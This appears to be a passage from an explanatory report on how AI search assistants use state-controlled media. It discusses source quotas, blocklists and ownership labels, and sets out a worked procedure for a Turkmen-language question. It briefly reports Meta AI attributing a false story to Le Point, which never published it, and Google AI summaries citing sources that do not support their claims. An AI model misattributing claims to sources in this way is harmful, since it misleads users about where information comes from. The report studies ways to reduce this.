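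A quota may be more practical than a reliability score. The system could take at most two of its six passages from outlets controlled by the government that the question is about, and the rest from other sources on the subject. Like weighting outlets by subject in training, this uses the existing labels of outlet and country. In the example above, where nine in ten pages were official, a quota would remove the 59 per cent chance of reading only official pages, if the search can find others. Nobody has published a test of such a quota on questions about leaders.

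Exclusion lists go further and drop the sites entirely. The Global Disinformation Index tested a list of 191 sites with Claude. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34, but the sample is too small to show an effect in either direction.

One possible reason is that the same articles appear elsewhere. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (2024), a project that studies foreign interference, found RT articles reprinted word for word by state-controlled or state-captured outlets in Cambodia, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and four other countries. Blocking RT leaves those copies available. A blocklist can also remove the only source on a subject without supplying another. A government's own news agency is often the best evidence of what the government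 announced, such as the name of a new minister.

### Naming owners and admitting gaps

Developers can also leave official pages in the results and tell the user who publishes them, which takes more than a link. In the Global Disinformation Index's test, one of Claude Sonnet 5's two ways of searching the web produced no citations, so the researchers had to infer its sources from the answers. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study that found about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries were not supported by the cited sources.

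Counting links to state media reveals little about whether a model accepts the outlets' claims. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, put about 180 questions on three conflicts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and told them to cite their sources. State-aligned outlets appeared in 57 per cent of the answers (FDD, 2026). That figure includes Qatar's Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency as well as Pravda, and it would count an answer that quoted a claim to refute it the same as one that repeated the claim as fact.

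A useful label names the government that controls the outlet, makes clear when the outlet is reporting on that government, and appears early in the answer. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer did not warn that official confirmation was missing until the sixth paragraph. A short phrase at the start of a sentence, such as "According to the state news agency, which the government controls," informs even readers who stop there.

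Sometimes the most accurate answer is that no independent source exists. Claude came close to saying this about Volnoye. It attributed the claim of the capture to Russian state media, explained that every report it had found traced back to the Russian Defence Ministry, and named the kinds of independent source it had failed to find.

Search tools rarely do a good job of flagging low-quality results. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) used a model to find results pages that deserved Google's low-quality warning banner. Google had put the banner on 2.0 per cent of those pages in the first round of searches and 2.6 per cent in the second. By the third round, it showed no such banners at all.

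*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with four collections of documents, from an up-to-date Wikipedia to the live web. Models answered most accurately with live search, but it made them worse at recognising questions that have no answer. They did better at this with a poor collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia, perhaps because the pages were so plainly unhelpful. An official communiqué may be harder for a model to discount because it looks like a good answer. It would be safer for the retrieval system to check for independent coverage than to leave this to the model. After removing copies, the system can count the outlets outside the government's control that cover the subject and add a warning whenever the count is zero.

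### A Turkmen question about power cuts

Almost none of these tests cover a low-resource language. NPR asked its questions in English, Demos used three large European languages, and Li and colleagues combine their results across languages. The closest evidence comes from the EBU's test in Georgian and Gazzetta's in Persian.

So a good procedure for such a language has to combine parts that researchers have tested elsewhere. Suppose a user asks in Turkmen what President Berdimuhamedov has done about the power cuts of June 2026.

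1. **Search.** The system writes queries in Turkmen, Russian and English, with the president's name as each language spells it. Each query asks about power cuts, protests and the president separately, because a page about the protest may never name him.
2. **Sort.** It removes copies and records who controls each outlet and when each page appeared. It keeps at most two pages from Turkmen state outlets.
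3. **Compare.** Suppose that the useful results are RFE/RL's report of the protest and the state agency's account of the cabinet meeting on 12 June. The first is evidence that people protested. The second is evidence of what the government chose to announce, and silence about power cuts in it would not prove that the president did nothing.
4. **Write.** The model answers in Turkmen, and attaches a source to each statement.
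5. **Check.** A separate pass compares each sentence with the passage it cites and deletes those without support.

In English, the answer might read:

> RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported in June 2026 that hundreds of people in Turkmenistan had protested over power cuts. The search found no record of the president's response. The government-controlled state news agency reported on his cabinet meeting of 12 June. The results included no independent outlet based in Turkmenistan, so this account may be incomplete.

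Many users would find this kind of answer less satisfying than a confident paragraph. It also requires a model that can write Turkmen well enough to keep the difference between "reported" and "happened" clear, and someone who reads Turkmen should check this.

The same question in English should produce the same facts and the same warning. If the Turkmen answer omits the protest, the developer can check the retrieved passages for RFE/RL's report. If the report is missing, the search failed. If it is there, the cause is more likely to be what the model learned in training, and changing the sources again will not help much.

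A modest experiment could measure how well the whole procedure works. A team could ask one model the same questions in Khmer about Cambodia's leaders with no documents, with only state media, with only foreign broadcasters, and with both under a quota and clear labels. Scoring the answers against a list of facts, such as the one about Hun Manet's rise to power, would show which mix of sources leads to the fewest omissions.
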